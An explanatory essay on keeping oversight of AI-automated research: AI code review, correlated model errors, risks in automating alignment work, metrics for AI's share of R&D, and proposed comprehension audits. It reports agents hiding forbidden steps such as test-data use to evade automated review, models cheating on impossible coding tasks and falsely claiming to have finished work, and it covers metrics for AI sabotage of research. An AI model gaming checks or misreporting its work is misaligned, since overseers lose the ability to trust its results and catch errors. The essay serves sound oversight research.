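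Published results for AI reviewers may therefore not apply to AI-written work. According to Anthropic, an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code and missed these bugs, so the result doesn't show how well Claude catches mistakes in its own code, which now makes up most of the company's new code.

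Some research already uses the same AI model to write code and to check that the code follows the rules. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 for both tasks in safety experiments. They detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. In some, the agent had hidden a forbidden step, such as the use of test data, to get past the automated review. The true rate could be higher, since some cheating may have gone undetected. The operating system also blocked the agents from accessing one set of test questions, a protection that didn't depend on the reviewing model.

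Using another company's model may add less independence than people expect. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four providers a set of published papers and asked for new hypotheses. They scored the answers' similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For materials science papers, answers from different providers averaged 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. For biology papers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. In materials science, taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6.

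This experiment tested hypotheses, not reviews, and Bisht and colleagues did not measure whether two reviewers make the same mistakes. That matters more than how often they agree, since they may agree because both are right. Until someone measures it, it seems safer to vary the kind of check as well as the model. Counting the removed records, or having a person read ten of them, doesn't rely on a language model's assumptions about patients. The record should show which model reviewed the work and what it was given, since a reviewer that saw only the code could not have noticed that the removed records had different visit dates.

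### Why safety research is a harder case

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Companies hope that agents will do much of this research and help to show that each new system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the AI Security Institute, argues that such a plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. The argument rests on five premises:

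1. **Some essential tasks are hard to check.** A company cannot give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what happens. Researchers have to test something safer, such as honesty under questioning, and then judge how much the result reveals about behaviour that matters. There is no clear standard for that judgement, and people tend to get such questions wrong in systematic ways.
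2. **The errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss.** Training on human approval discourages mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is taking a test.
3. **Agents produce a large volume of research.** The total number of errors rises, and reviewers have less time for each piece of work.
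4. **The results are correlated.** Copies of one model have the same training and may have the same blind spots, so their studies can all be wrong together.
5. **Errors may come to light too late.** In physics, later experiments usually expose a mistake. A company that trusts a false safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw.

Correlation between papers can be a problem even if each paper is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a new system is safe as if it is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds that the system is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so someone who started at 50% should now be 99.9% confident. But if all ten rest on the same untested theory of how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would justify only 67% confidence.

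Attribution helps with some of these premises much more than with others.

| Premise | What a good record adds |
|---|---|
| Hard-to-check tasks | The name of whoever made the judgement, but not whether it was right |
| Errors reviewers miss | The number of attempts that came before the approved one |
| Large volume | A way to search and sample the work, though no less of it to read |
| Correlated results | The models, data and methods that several studies have in common |
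| Late discovery | A faster recall after someone finds the flaw |

Attribution helps most with correlated results. If the record shows that one model version wrote all ten papers and another copy of it reviewed them, nobody should count them as ten independent findings. A theory that all ten rely on is harder to spot, because it won't appear in a list of models and files unless someone writes it down. Attribution helps least with tasks that are hard to check, and the argument depends on those tasks.

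The evidence for the argument is uneven. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished a task in 29% of samples. These tests show that agents' reports can be misleading. But the testers caught these cases, so the figures don't show how many errors a careful review would miss. Newer models have also since replaced both systems. The paper acknowledges that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expects errors to become harder to catch as agents take on harder tasks.

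The paper proposes an experiment that would give better evidence. An agent hides errors in a collection of research papers, and teams with AI assistance try to find them. If half of the teams also had the full provenance records, the experiment could measure how much attribution helps.

### Safety tasks that agents already do well

Chen and colleagues found that agents can make rapid progress when success is measurable. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on several benchmarks and tried again. For all ten behaviours, the model trained with the top-scoring method also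 beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to write down an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 per hour to run, while the researchers received $150 per hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

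The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The study is good evidence that agents can find promising methods cheaply, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

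It also doesn't refute the argument about automated alignment. Chen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because benchmarks, rather than human opinion, measure whether a method works. An agent may be excellent at lowering a deception score even if nobody knows how well that score predicts deception in a far more capable system.

Anthropic describes a similar division of labour in an earlier project. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

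The record in the study by Chen and colleagues is a good model for research done mostly by AI. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze that paper before any result came in. Any edit to approved code required a new approval. The agents posted each result with its code, and a shared leaderboard ranked every method, so readers can see that the winning method was one of about 150. Labeling the code as human or AI would have been almost useless here, because agents wrote the methods.

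### How AI companies measure AI's share of research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following the automation of AI research and development (R&D).

| Source of data | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; people, AI and mixed teams compared; detection of deliberate sabotage; misaligned behaviour; computing power needed for a given performance |
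| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; use of computing power; computing's share of spending; actions AI may take with or without human approval |

Several of these metrics are meant to reveal what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its work rose at the same time, that would be a warning sign.

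The defect metric is the most relevant to tracing errors. A company would randomly sample AI-generated code changes, data analyses and training logs. For each item, it would record the type of human review, how much AI helped with that review, and any defects found, including their severity and how long they took to find. Chan and colleagues warn that this may require software to track which parts of mixed outputs AI wrote. This becomes less difficult as AI's share of the work grows, but records of who checked the work remain essential.

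Simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed work could still mislead. For example, 6% of reviewed changes might have known defects, compared with 3% of unreviewed ones. People may have reviewed the riskier changes, and the reviews themselves will have uncovered some of the defects. A company could make the comparison fairer by choosing at random which changes receive a closer review.

Two companies already publish some figures, but they count very different things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much R&D AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Campbell (2026) reported the best-known result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the time that agents and people spend working.

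| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines of merged code that its records attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | R&D work that Claude "leads" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Over 90% | R&D work in which AI at least "collaborates" |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Agent workdays for each human workday |

Subtracting Claude's share of the code from 100% does not give the human share. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's lines, and that the remaining lines include code generated by other software. Its leaders have given a higher estimate of Claude's share, 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code.

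The 26% figure depends on what "leads" means. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The definition does not require the person to understand what they approve.

OpenAI adds up the time its agents spend running and divides it into eight-hour days. On that basis, agents account for about 76% of all working time in its research organisation. But one person can run many agents at once, and an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does. The figures also leave out some agent use. OpenAI reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

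OpenAI also breaks down its agents' output by type of work, and very little of it is high-level planning. This suggests that people still set the direction, but the breakdown counts tokens, and an agent may need only one sentence to make a decision that redirects a month of work.

A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a more general objection, that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines of code a day. It still writes those 100 lines by hand, but an agent now adds 400 lines of charts that nobody would have bothered to make before. The AI share is 80%, although AI has replaced none of the team's work. For the same reason, engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, according to a guess in a post on the same blog.

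Measuring AI's effect on progress directly may be more useful. According to a summary by Globaia, the evaluator METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It also concluded that AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

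### Testing whether people understand the work

None of these figures shows whether anyone understands what the agents produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The paper, published in October 2026, proposes testing this understanding directly.

An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study the code, plans and results before telling the team. The auditor would then call a meeting at short notice, so the team has little time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, the team would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they got the results. They could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

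The team has to show that it thoroughly understands the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and that it knows the findings and their analysis well. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if no one in the field knows. No single member has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. These consequences apply to the project, and the proposal forbids using the results to appraise or discipline staff, which should make people more willing to admit what they don't know.

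A modest number of audits could detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. To catch less common problems, auditors would therefore also have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that received little human review.

#### Evidence that attention is declining

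The paper supports its case with data on code changes in open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from the small group of accounts that submit them in very large numbers.

Comments per line may have fallen because reviewers are giving about as much feedback as before while contributors submit more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If contributors had received the same number of comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level, close to what the study found. This comparison is rough, because one figure is a median and the other combines many projects. Each line still gets less attention, but telling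 reviewers to try harder would not solve the problem.

#### Would an audit have caught the filter?

Pike could have satisfied an auditor who asked only for reasons, but the proposal's grading guide also covers assumptions and unusual cases. If the auditor had thought to ask what happens to a patient with two visits, the question would have exposed the mistake in a minute.

A team can pass despite a flawed analysis, as in the earlier example of the omitted test run, so a pass is not evidence that the results are right.

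No company has tried the method. The paper estimates that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months and roughly 1,000 hours in total (about 45 per audit), plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. It concedes that a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the test was poor. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may also hesitate to fail it.

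### Does understanding matter more than authorship?

Understanding the work does more to prevent errors than recording who did it. Someone who understood both the filter and the data could have stopped the paper, but even with a perfect record of who typed each line, the mistake would have remained. The proposal for comprehension audits follows the same reasoning, holding people accountable if they directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI did.

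Understanding is less useful after an error has gone uncaught. Even if Pike understood the filter completely, Pike could not tell from that which 30 sessions in the laboratory might contain the same mistake. Finding them requires records of the model version, the sessions and the links between files.

Human understanding also has limits in safety research, where it matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that agents may produce correct safety arguments that no person can follow. A strict rule that someone must understand the work would block these arguments along with incorrect ones. It would also limit research to the speed at which people can read, and Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck. Companies in a race will be reluctant to accept such a rule, but there is good reason to accept it for safety research, because a false assurance may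 do harm before anyone can correct it.

People can also understand an argument and all be wrong about it, as the premise about hard-to-check tasks predicts. Neither an audit by someone who shares the team's assumptions nor a review by a second copy of the model would help. If a company relies on a result to decide whether an AI system is safe to release, it therefore needs a person who can explain the result and a check that doesn't rely on the author's assumptions. It also needs a record good enough for a recall, but that record usually doesn't need to include how many lines a person typed.
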